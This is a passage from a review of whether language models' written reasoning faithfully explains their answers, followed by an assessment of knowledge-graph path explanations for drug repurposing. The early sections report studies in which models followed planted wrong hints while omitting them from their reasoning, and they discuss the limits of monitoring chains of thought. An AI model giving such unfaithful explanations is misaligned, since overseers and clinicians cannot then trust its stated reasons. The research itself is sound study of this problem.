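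Newer models differ widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong option. One hint quoted a Stanford professor, and another was a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size hardly mattered. These rates are rough because they depend on how the hints are worded and how the text is scored. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in this study, probably in part because the hints were more explicit than Chen's. Across all 12 models, one scoring method gave 69.7% and another gave 82.6%.

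Young also compared the thinking text with the shorter answer meant for the user. A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed medical study. It tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. In one experiment, the prompt included a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." With a correct hint, the models got at least 99 of the 100 questions right. The table shows the results with a wrong hint.

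| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. None of the three models mentioned a correct hint.

The models followed a hint worded as a plain fact, which is not very surprising. Their failure to acknowledge the hint matters more, but the experiment may exaggerate how often this happened. The prompt limited each explanation to two to four sentences, and a program then searched for set phrases such as "the hint suggests". Afolabi and colleagues didn't score any separate thinking text, which is where Young found most of the acknowledgements. They also tried a version of Turpin's test in which the correct option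 was always B in the examples. This had almost no effect, and the models chose B at most 2% of the time when it was wrong.

Ji, Guo and colleagues ran a larger test in *MedOmni-45°*, with 1,804 medical questions, seven kinds of hint and seven models from 2024 and 2025. When a hint changed GPT-4o's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 20–30% of the time. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the rate was as high as 84%. The average rate across the models was less than 10% when the hint was hidden in structured data or referred to the model's own earlier answer. Without hints, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models and QwQ-32B the least, so accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning mentions what changed its answer.

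In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models by altering the text and images in questions about chest X-rays. Cues in the text shifted the models' explanations more than cues in the image did, although the questions were about the image. On causal attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, the proprietary models scored 25.0% and the open ones 1.4%. A model could also mention a planted cue without basing its explanation on the X-ray.

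Readers may not notice what an explanation leaves out. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three commercial models' replies to 30 questions from an online health forum, on scales from 1 to 5. For medical accuracy, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople trusted all three about equally (3.98, 3.91 and 3.83). Their trust rose with the physicians' accuracy ratings for Gemini (a correlation of 0.47) but hardly at all for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12). A physician who only reads a reply can judge whether the medicine is sound but not what produced the reply, so the physicians' ratings don't measure faithfulness, as the paper claims they do.

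An explanation that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in what it does say. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, although any short text has to leave out most of what a model computes. On three small models, the usual hint test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. They then generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With hints in metadata, generating more explanations made little difference. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so some of the reasoning classed as unfaithful did affect the answer.

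The distinction is fair, but it does little to reassure laboratory scientists, who normally read one explanation, not 16. If a model proposed a drug mainly because many papers mention it, an explanation that omits that reason is misleading, even if every sentence in the explanation influenced the answer.

### Removing a step

Hint tests show whether something is missing from the written reasoning. To test whether the answer depends on that reasoning, in 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' chains short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied a good deal from task to task. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical image models, notes that earlier tests of this kind don't control for deference. A model may follow an altered chain simply because it is in the prompt, just as it follows a hint.

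Afolabi and colleagues altered the question instead. Each model answered in at most five steps and attached to each step an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and had the model answer again. Causal density is the average share of redactions that change the answer:

$$\text{causal density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{T_i}$$

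*N* is the number of questions, *T* the number of steps for a question, and *c* the number of redactions that change its answer. The damage rate is the average share of redactions that make the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the average share that make the answer right, among questions it first got wrong.

Suppose that a model answers three questions:

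| Question | First answer | Steps | Effect of the redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 4 | One makes the answer wrong |
| 2 | Right | 5 | None changes the answer |
| 3 | Wrong | 4 | One makes it right, one leads to another wrong answer |

The causal density is the average of 1/4, 0 and 2/4, or 0.25. The damage rate is the average of 1/4 and 0, or 0.125. The rescue rate is 1/4, or 0.25, because only one question counts toward it. The rescue rate is twice the damage rate, although the redactions spoiled one answer and rescued one.

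The next table gives the actual results. The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the other columns, of how many answers would change if someone redacted one random quotation in each of the 100 questions.

| Model | Right at first | Causal density | Damage | Rescue | Answers spoiled | Answers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
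| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that the models often wrote their reasoning to justify an answer they had reached another way. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) repeats the finding as "only around ten percent" of steps being individually causal, but notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

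But the experiment removed clues from the question, not steps from the written reasoning, and the model then wrote new reasoning. If the answer changed, the missing clue mattered, but the model might have used that clue directly, without relying on the sentence it wrote about it. The 10% therefore measures how much the answers depend on single clues in the question.

Removing a clue can also have no effect even though the model used it. In the paper's example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The first redaction removes "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions his hospital stays for bacterial infections. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. If any two of three clues are enough, redacting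 one never changes the answer, and the causal density is 0 even for a model that used all three. Redacting two at a time would reveal the dependence. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single redactions give only a lower bound.

Their comparison of damage and rescue is weaker. They conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, because the rescue rate was higher than the damage rate for all three models. But the rescue rates are based on only 8, 14 and 11 wrong answers, and the last two columns of the table suggest the opposite. Accuracy also fell for every model, by 2 points for ChatGPT, 8 for Claude and 5 for Gemini. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall as 1 point, but its table gives 8, which fits the damage and rescue rates.) A rescue isn't a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because if redacting a clue corrects a wrong answer, the clue probably misled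 the model and so influenced its answer. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeat runs of the unaltered questions.

A test that acts on the written step itself produced a very different figure. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six invented facts, much like paths through a knowledge graph. The model wrote down the entity it reached at each step. The researchers then ran a second version in which one step led to a different entity, and copied the model's activations for that step into the first run. They counted a success only if the final answer changed to the one the new entity implied.

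With the 4-billion-parameter model, 76.9% of the steps passed this test, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the same activations to a random position. When they edited the text of the step instead, the figure was 88.2%, so text editing may overstate how much a model relies on its reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse on longer chains, falling from 68% with two steps to 30% with six.

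The 76.9% and 10% figures are consistent because the tests differed. With invented facts, the models had nothing to remember and no extra clues, so they had to work through the steps. With exam questions, they could use both memory and extra clues. Real drug mechanisms probably fall between the two, because a model may know the drug and the disease but not the link between them.

A model doesn't necessarily use the reasoning it writes, even when that reasoning is in a structured form. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests models that fill in a set structure before they answer, a setup close to reasoning-chain extraction. When the researchers edited the structure, the answers followed it less reliably than their agreement with the original structure would suggest. The models also followed edits that corrected the structure less often than edits that made it wrong.

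### The case against written reasoning, and the reply

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that written reasoning alone is not enough to explain an answer. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step has to make a difference to the answer, the answer has to depend on the reasoning, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning should be sound. (They are not entirely consistent about the last condition, since a model can give a faithful account of bad reasoning.)

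They also give examples that don't involve hints. In one, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without noting the correction. In another, researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

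Barez and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because a transformer processes information along many routes at once, while a text can describe only one sequence of steps. Several routes may also lead to the same answer, so if a researcher blocks one, the model can still reach the answer by another. This would explain why deleting a step often leaves the answer unchanged. It also means that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the step, which is the same problem that spare clues cause in exam questions.

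Barez and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, using GPT-4o to classify them. In 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, a central claim relied on the written reasoning being faithful. They consider written reasoning useful for communication and for monitoring models, and don't want researchers to abandon it. But they want anyone who presents it as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result.

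The main reply is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. Within a transformer, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. On those tasks, at least part of what it writes must contribute to the answer.

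Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a calculation. They count the longest series of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can perform one after another between two written tokens. For a standard transformer, this number grows in proportion to

$$L\,(\log T+\log D)$$

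where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the length of the vectors. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. Writing another token lets the model run through all its layers again, starting from what it has just written.

The calculation shows that there is a limit, but not which tasks exceed it. One step in a drug mechanism may take many such operations, and nobody knows how many. In the circuit-tracing experiments, models went from Dallas to Texas to the state capital without writing out the steps, so the limit is at least two simple steps.

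Models don't seem to need written reasoning to answer many medical questions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on 87 tasks based on real clinical texts. Of 95 models, 82 did worse when they reasoned in writing. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1.

In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", as Afolabi and colleagues recount. A model that works out the diagnosis should choose the new option, because the diagnosis is no longer listed. Accuracy fell substantially for every model, which Bedi and colleagues attribute to pattern matching. This is a reasonable interpretation, although models may also just tend to avoid choosing "none". The test also doesn't show whether the written reasoning affected the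 answers, since a model could match patterns in its reasoning too.

Even when the writing is necessary, it can leave out something important. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used difficult diagnoses that a model gave less than 1% of the time without written reasoning. They then added or removed one fact about the patient. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability *p*₁ when the prompt includes the fact and *p*₀ when it doesn't, the fact influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

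$$R=\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

For example, if the probability rises from 40% to 50%, the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as an influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write in order to convert laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's age affects the diagnosis separately, in a single pass through the network. The argument that the model needs to write out its reasoning therefore holds for some of the reasoning, but the text can still omit the rest of the computation. They suspect that the text is reliable only for factors that the model needs many consecutive steps to process.

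### Where biomedical discovery fits

Some discovery tasks depend more on written reasoning than others. Proposing a disease for a known drug may take only recall or an analogy with a similar drug, so a model could choose the disease without writing anything and add a mechanism afterwards. It is much less likely to reconcile 30 papers that disagree about dose, tissue and direction of effect without writing anything down, so its notes probably do shape the conclusion.

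Many of the systems that produce written explanations are closer to the easy case. DrugReX completed its ranking before GPT-4 wrote anything, and most of the prompts in HypoKG named the disease. Asking a model to explain how a drug might treat a particular disease works much like giving it the hint "the correct answer is B", because the model can argue for the link whether or not it would have proposed it. Training on reasoning chains that a teacher model wrote after being given the answer may strengthen this tendency.

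The exam results can't show how often this happens with new hypotheses. A new hypothesis has no established answer to recall and no list of options, so the model may rely more on what it writes. The model may also be influenced more by factors that are absent from exam questions, such as how much research exists on a drug.

A direct test would use drug–disease links reported after the model was trained, as in the experiment proposed for graph paths, but would mix them with similar pairs for which trials found no benefit. The model would judge whether each drug is likely to help, first without written reasoning and then with it. Researchers would then change the reasoning, or one fact in the prompt, and have the model continue from there.

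| Change | If the judgement depends on the reasoning | If the reasoning only justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow no writing | The judgement often changes | It stays the same |
| Reverse a step, so that the drug raises a harmful protein instead of lowering it | The model now expects harm | It still recommends the drug |
| Reword a step but keep its meaning | The judgement stays the same | It stays the same |
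| Remove every step that supports one point | The model becomes less confident | Its confidence stays the same |
| State that the drug has been studied very little | Any change in the judgement comes with a reason in the text | The judgement changes without one |

Rewording a step is a control, because an answer that changes with the wording alone is too unstable to test. Repeated runs would again show how much change to expect by chance. With an open model, researchers could also reverse the step in the activations, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, to check that the model isn't just deferring to edited text. They should separately report the pairs for which the model gave the same judgement without writing out its reasoning, because a good average could hide cases where the reasoning made no difference.

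## Does a path of true steps make the conclusion likely?

A model can follow a path faithfully and still reach a false conclusion. One of the steps may be false, or the steps may all be true but describe different circumstances. A large graph also connects so many drugs and diseases that a false conclusion will often have a plausible path too.

### Errors in the edges

Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, measured how often edges are wrong in practice. SemRep is the program behind SemMedDB, which in 2019 held about 98 million extracted statements from over 29 million abstracts. They compared its output with relations that people had annotated by hand:

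| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General relations, strict matching | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| General relations, relaxed matching | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Kilicoglu and colleagues consider the relaxed scores the fairer description. The largest source of error, at 26.9%, was misidentifying what a name refers to. One of SemRep's vocabularies lists "influenza" as a synonym for the influenza vaccine, and the word "best" can match an eye disease named after a Dr Best. The developers have blocked both matches and hundreds of others.

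A precision of 0.69 may be good enough for a search engine, but errors compound along a path. If each edge is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, a path of *n* edges is right throughout with probability *pⁿ*:

| Precision of each edge | Two edges all right | Four edges all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 24% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 92% |

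Treating errors as independent is a simplification. If SemRep misidentifies a protein, the edges on both sides of it can be wrong for the same reason, so errors cluster and more paths are error-free than independence would predict. Developers can also require each edge to come from at least two papers. If each extraction is wrong 30% of the time, two independent extractions are both wrong 9% of the time, and a four-edge path is right 69% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a program tends to repeat its mistakes on similar wording.

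A false edge often joins two entities that have no real connection, which creates a shortcut that programs searching for short paths will find. The edges on a surprising path may therefore be less accurate than the average edge in the graph.

Newer extractors use trained models. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach* (2024) adds a classifier to find relations that SemRep's rules miss. Any such system would need a precision of about 0.97 on each edge for its four-edge paths to be right 90% of the time.

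SemRep also misses many stated relations. If the literature stated each of a path's four relations in only one sentence, SemRep, with a recall of 0.42, would extract all four about 3% of the time. Important relations appear in many sentences, so the true figure is higher, but the absence of a path from an extracted graph is still weak evidence against a hypothesis. SemRep may also have missed a finding that contradicts a path it did extract.

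This arithmetic does not apply to an edge based on co-occurrence, because such an edge represents no claim that could be right or wrong. *Repurposing Zileuton as a Depression Drug* (2020) notes that hypotheses based on co-occurrence within abstracts include a high percentage of false positives. Co-occurrence edges can make up most of a graph. The graph presented in *THBKG* (Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera, 2026) records when each piece of evidence appeared, and co-mentions in the literature account for 7.27 million of its 10.95 million dated edges.

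### True steps that do not combine

In the 1990s, researchers had good reasons to think that blocking TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation, would help people with multiple sclerosis. They had found TNF in the damaged areas of patients' brains, and blocking it protected mice from a similar disease. The drug lenercept blocked TNF. A knowledge graph could express the hypothesis as a path of two triples, "lenercept, inhibits, TNF" and "TNF, contributes to, multiple sclerosis", each supported by a good paper.

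A trial of lenercept in 168 patients, published in 1999, found that those who took the drug had more attacks than those on placebo. Later work in mice suggested that this may be because TNF also helps repair myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Blocking TNF may therefore reduce one kind of harm but prevent the repair of another. A graph could contain an edge for each effect, but a path through the first edge wouldn't show the second.

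In their review *Contexts and contradictions* (2022), Daniel Sosa and Russ Altman argue that reasoning over a graph of published findings can go wrong because the edges leave out context, such as the tissue in which an interaction occurs. Missing context can also make two true findings appear to contradict each other. For example, a drug might raise the level of a protein in the liver and lower it in the brain, and a graph without tissues would contain both an "increases" edge and a "decreases" edge. A program can then use whichever edge completes its path. *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery* (Sosa, Neculae and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier analysis of SemMedDB found more than 500,000 inconsistent triples.

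Paths also often leave out dose. In 2020 a laboratory reported that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, stopped the virus that causes COVID-19 from multiplying in cultured cells. The effective concentration was dozens of times higher than an approved dose produces in the blood, and large randomised trials found no meaningful benefit. A path from ivermectin through the virus to the disease still looks convincing because it omits the concentration needed.

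Hazra and Anandaram (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, say that a candidate needs more than a connection in a network. The drug has to push the target in the direction that helps, at a concentration achievable in patients, and in the setting of the disease. Lenercept arguably failed the first requirement and ivermectin the second. A typical graph edge doesn't record whether a drug meets either requirement.

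Even a "treats" edge can leave out context, because a drug may be approved only alongside another drug or for certain patients. *InContext* (2021) compared the approved uses on US drug labels with those in databases whose curation is partly automated, such as DrugCentral. The overlap was significantly lower than precise drug repurposing requires.

Many prediction programs hardly use the meaning of the steps. Sosa and colleagues tested this by replacing the relations in two graphs, except the "treats" edges, with random ones, so that "inhibits" might become "causes". They then measured how well embedding methods could predict missing treatments. On a graph extracted from PubMed abstracts, performance fell by 16% with one method and 2% with another. On part of Hetionet, it fell by 34% and 23%. When they first removed three quarters of the triples, mainly those attached to hubs, the same scrambling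 reduced performance by 22–30% on the PubMed graph and 60–75% on Hetionet. The predictions seem to have depended mostly on which nodes had many connections, and more on the relations when that information was weaker. A system that displays "drug inhibits gene" beside such a prediction may be showing a relation that barely affected the score.

A language model can read the relations in a path but may not combine them all. Okonkwo and colleagues noticed that on long paths, models often concentrated on the strongest single step and ignored either the starting entity or the disease at the end. The resulting hypothesis can make biological sense for a step in the middle but give no reason to connect the starting entity to the disease.

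### How easily a graph supplies a path

The Multiscale Interactome, the larger of the two graphs used to test TESSERA, has 29,698 nodes. According to Jakhar and colleagues, 92% of them belong to one component in which every node can be reached from every other by following the edges. In the smaller graph, made from DrugMechDB, the largest such component contains 1% of the nodes.

Proteins and biological functions together also make up 92% of the larger graph, so the component probably consists of nearly all of them. In that case, any drug with an edge into the component has a path to any disease with an edge out of it. The path can be short, because each node has 31 outgoing edges on average, and 31 × 31 × 31 is 29,791, slightly more than the number of nodes. Many routes overlap, so three steps from a typical node won't reach the whole graph, but some nodes have far more than 31 edges, up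 to 2,299.

*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* reports an average of 12 relevant paths for each repurposing hypothesis in Hetionet. Many of the paths it found in PrimeKG contained only links between drugs and the diseases they treat, with no genes or pathways.

Bayes' rule shows how much a path should change someone's mind. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1% of proposed drug–disease pairs are true treatments, that 95% of the true pairs have a convincing path, and that 80% of the false ones do too. The probability that a pair with a convincing path is true is

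$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{path})=\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.80\times0.99}\approx0.012$$

If 95% of true pairs and 80% of false pairs have a convincing path, finding one raises the probability that a pair is true from 1% to about 1.2%. The increase is small because such paths are only 1.19 times as common among true pairs as among false ones. To make the pair as likely true as false, a convincing path would have to appear in fewer than 1% of false pairs.

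A prior of 1% may be too high. Himmelstein and colleagues scored 209,168 compound–disease pairs, and their list of known treatments had 755 entries, or about one for every 277 pairs. Some of the other pairs will be undiscovered treatments, so the true rate is higher, and a program that has already narrowed down the candidates starts from a higher prior.

If a pair had 12 independent paths, each with the same weight as the one above, the probability would rise from 1% to about 7%. Paths that run through the same protein or rest on the same few papers would raise it less, because they largely repeat the same evidence.

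With these figures, a missing path is more informative than a path. If a pair had no path, its probability of being a true treatment would fall from 1% to about 0.25%. Looking for paths may therefore be a reasonable way to discard hypotheses, if the graph covers the relevant biology well enough for true treatments to have paths.

### Hubs and well-studied genes

Some nodes have many edges because of their biology, and others because many people have studied them, which is called study bias or inspection bias. Once a gene is linked to cancer, laboratories test it for links to other diseases and publish what they find, so it gains edges that an equally important but less studied gene does not.

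Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured how far the number of edges alone can predict a connection. For two nodes with *u* and *v* edges, in a network with *m* edges in total, they estimate the probability of an edge as

$$P=\frac{uv}{\sqrt{(uv)^2+(m-u-v+1)^2}}$$

In a network of 10,000 edges between genes and diseases, a gene with 100 edges and a disease with 50 have a 45% chance of being connected. A gene and a disease with five edges each have a 0.25% chance. The formula contains no information about what the gene does or what the disease is.

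Node degree alone predicts edges well. Zietz and colleagues used only degrees to reconstruct 20 of the networks that make up Hetionet, and the AUROC was at least 0.95 for 17 of them. When they hid 30% of the edges and predicted those, the AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the networks.

The AUROC was only about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they used degrees from a protein-interaction network based partly on published papers to predict interactions that laboratories had found by testing proteins systematically. The degrees helped a lot in predicting which interactions the first network contained, but hardly helped in predicting which ones the systematic experiments would find. A program that favours hubs can therefore score highly on hidden edges from its own graph without having learned much about biology.

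Explicit reasoning over paths doesn't automatically solve this problem. Bertl and Sinno favour systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, but they acknowledge that one such system, MARS, could still take shortcuts through nodes with many connections.

### Controls for an uninformative path

One control uses scrambled graphs, like those of Himmelstein and colleagues, in which every node keeps its number of edges. The XSwap method makes them by repeatedly picking two edges, such as "drug A binds protein 1" and "drug B binds protein 2", and swapping their ends, so that A binds 2 and B binds 1. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related* uses 200 such graphs to work out how high a path score would be by chance. If a drug and a disease score just as highly in most of the scrambled graphs, their connection reflects how many edges they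 have rather than which ones.

This control removes the general advantage of hubs but can't recover edges that nobody has looked for. It also tests only whether a connection is unusual, so a drug that makes a disease worse can pass easily. Penalising hubs directly can hide real treatments. In *Time-resolved evaluation of compound repositioning predictions on a text-mined knowledge network*, Mayers, Li and colleagues (2019) found that their hub penalty practically erased the amino acid cysteine, which appears throughout the biomedical literature. Their model never predicted cysteine as a treatment for bronchiectasis, a lung disease, even when its training data included that use.

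A second control is to choose the false pairs carefully. Researchers often pick them at random, which tends to match a well-studied drug with a disease that has few edges. A program can reject these pairs without using any information about mechanism. A harder test matches each true treatment with a false one whose drug and disease have about as many edges and papers as those in the true pair. Drugs that failed in trials are especially useful, because someone once found the case for them convincing. If lenercept gets as good a path for multiple sclerosis as a successful drug does, the path hasn't helped to tell them apart.

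A third control splits the evidence by date. Mayers and colleagues applied hub-penalised path counts to SemMedDB, where every edge has a publication date. The AUROC was 0.95 when they hid random treatments and tested whether the program could recover them. It was about 0.8 when they used the graph as it stood in 1985 and tested it on drugs approved later. Across all the years they tried, the AUROC fell to about 0.70 for drugs approved more than five years after the graph's date. Drugs closer to approval were easier to predict, perhaps because papers had already described some of their effects.

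The program's 1985 predictions relied mainly on known treatments. When Mayers and colleagues removed all the "treats" edges, the AUROC fell by 0.098. Removing the links between related drugs, or those between related diseases, lowered it by only 0.015, and most other types of edge mattered less. The edges between genes and diseases, which a mechanistic path usually needs, contributed very little. Replacing the 1985 versions of these edges with modern ones raised the AUROC by 0.004, while replacing them with versions from 1950 raised it by 0.011.

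A date split is reliable only if its dates are accurate. Mayers and colleagues cite asparaginase, a leukaemia drug that their model rated above 90% by 1981, 13 years before the 1994 approval date in their data. But US regulators had approved an earlier form of the drug in 1978, so the model was probably repeating what doctors already knew. With language models, there is also the problem that freezing the graph doesn't remove later papers from the training data, as Tyagin and colleagues found with HGCR.

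### Graph evidence and later success

The most direct test would be to have people rate the paths for many new hypotheses, then wait to see which hypotheses succeed. Siu and colleagues come closest with a retrospective test, though it scores prediction models instead of individual paths. They took 7,193 pairs of a drug target and a disease that had entered Phase II trials, which are usually the first to test whether a treatment works. For each pair, the models used only evidence from before that trial to predict whether a Phase III trial would follow within three years. About 9% of the pairs advanced.

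The table shows the rate at which the ten highest-ranked pairs in each area of medicine advanced, divided by the rate for the remaining pairs and averaged over 13 areas. A value of 1 would mean that the top ten advanced no more often than the rest.

| Pairs | Best graph models | Earlier model without a graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 7,193 | 4.3–4.5 | 2.65 |
| 5,239 with no direct evidence linking target and disease | 4.7–6.0 | about 0.5 |
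| 170 whose target was new to Phase II | about 1.2 | about 0.8 |

The second row is the best evidence here that indirect connections can be informative. These pairs had no direct edge from genetics, animal experiments or the literature, so the graph models had to use indirect connections. The graph models' advantage over the earlier model was statistically significant for this group but not for all the pairs together.

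The graph models were much less useful away from the top of the list. Over the whole set, their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the earlier model. The ranking could help a company choose a few programmes to fund, but it would be of little help in predicting whether a typical hypothesis would advance.

The connections that helped may have reflected precedent rather than mechanism. For the pair of IL17F, a protein, and psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease that often accompanies psoriasis, some of the strongest paths ran through a positive trial of an IL17F drug in psoriasis. That is a sensible reason for optimism, but it is precedent from a related disease. For targets that had never been in a Phase II trial, where there was less precedent to draw on, the advantage was small and not statistically significant. Siu and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive because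 there were only 170 such pairs.

A drug's advance to Phase III also doesn't show that it works. Companies decide which drugs to advance partly on the same published evidence that the models use, so a model can do well by learning what companies find persuasive. Siu and colleagues warn that a ranking trained this way may reinforce the field's existing focus instead of broadening it.

The type of evidence behind an edge probably matters more than the number of edges. Siu and colleagues cite several studies in which drugs succeeded about twice as often when human genetics supported the link between target and disease. They also attribute 40–50% of Phase II failures for lack of efficacy to a weak link between the two. In a typical path from a drug to a protein to a disease, the protein–disease step is therefore the one to examine first, but many graphs label it only "associated with".

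### Surprising answers

If well-documented steps make a path convincing, a search for convincing paths may lead back to known treatments. In *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built SerenQA, a benchmark relevant to this problem. It has 1,529 questions, mostly about links between drugs and diseases, with about four answers each. For every question, they ranked the answers by how relevant, novel and surprising they were, and hid the top 20%, usually one answer. They made three versions of the ranking, one with language models, one with experts who revised the models' rankings, and one with a formula.

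A language model then started from the remaining answers and searched the graph, up to three steps away, for the hidden ones. The search could in principle reach 99% of them, because they lay within three steps of a known answer. The best model found 5.0% of the answers that language models had ranked as surprising, 9.5% of those chosen by the experts, and 13.4% of those chosen by the formula.

These low rates are consistent with the concern about familiar answers but don't establish it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the same search would find unsurprising answers hidden in the same way. They also prompted the models to choose each next step partly by its supporting evidence, which favours well-studied entities. The hidden answers were facts already in the full graph, not discoveries confirmed later. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

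A better version would hide treatments discovered after a certain date, along with equally well-connected pairs that later failed. If the successful but unexpected treatments had weaker paths than the failures, ranking hypotheses by their paths would push the most valuable ones down the list.

### A path as a plan for an experiment

Bertl and Sinno would accept much of this criticism, since they want an evidence chain to guide experiments, not replace them. On this view, a path can be useful even if it barely changes the probability that a drug works, because it helps a laboratory choose what to test.

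Suppose that the four steps of a path have estimated probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. If the steps are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 0.42. A laboratory should probably test the last step first, since that experiment is the most likely to end the project early, but it couldn't tell this from the combined score alone. If the experiment costs $20,000 and a trial costs $5 million (these figures are also invented), testing that step for 100 such hypotheses would cost $2 million and save about 50 trials.

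The lenercept path was useful in this sense because it clearly predicted that blocking TNF would lead to fewer attacks, and the trial showed that this was wrong. But the trial harmed patients. A path that also included TNF's role in repairing myelin would have suggested doing an animal experiment first.

This defence works only if researchers are prepared to drop the hypothesis when the path fails. It can be reasonable to continue after ruling out one mechanism, because the drug may well act by another route. But when a graph contains a dozen paths for the same pair, researchers can replace each refuted path with the next and never give up on the drug. They can guard against this by choosing the path before the experiment and writing down which result would make them stop.

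## Do these explanations help experts judge a hypothesis?

Before a laboratory tests the weakest step of a path, someone has to decide whether the hypothesis deserves an experiment. An explanation that names no mechanism may be no use to that person, even if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. They may also find a false explanation very persuasive if it reads like good pharmacology.

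Developers often test explanations without involving the people who will read them. *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning* (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DBR-X, which predicts new uses for a drug from the uses of similar drugs and gives paths to explain each prediction. Its developers removed high-scoring edges to see whether the predictions got worse, altered the graph at random to see whether the explanations stayed the same, and compared the paths with the expert mechanisms in DrugMechDB. A system could do well on all three tests without helping a pharmacologist tell good candidates from bad ones.

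### What studies with readers measure

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a better result means |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Readers rate explanations or choose between them | Readers like the explanation |
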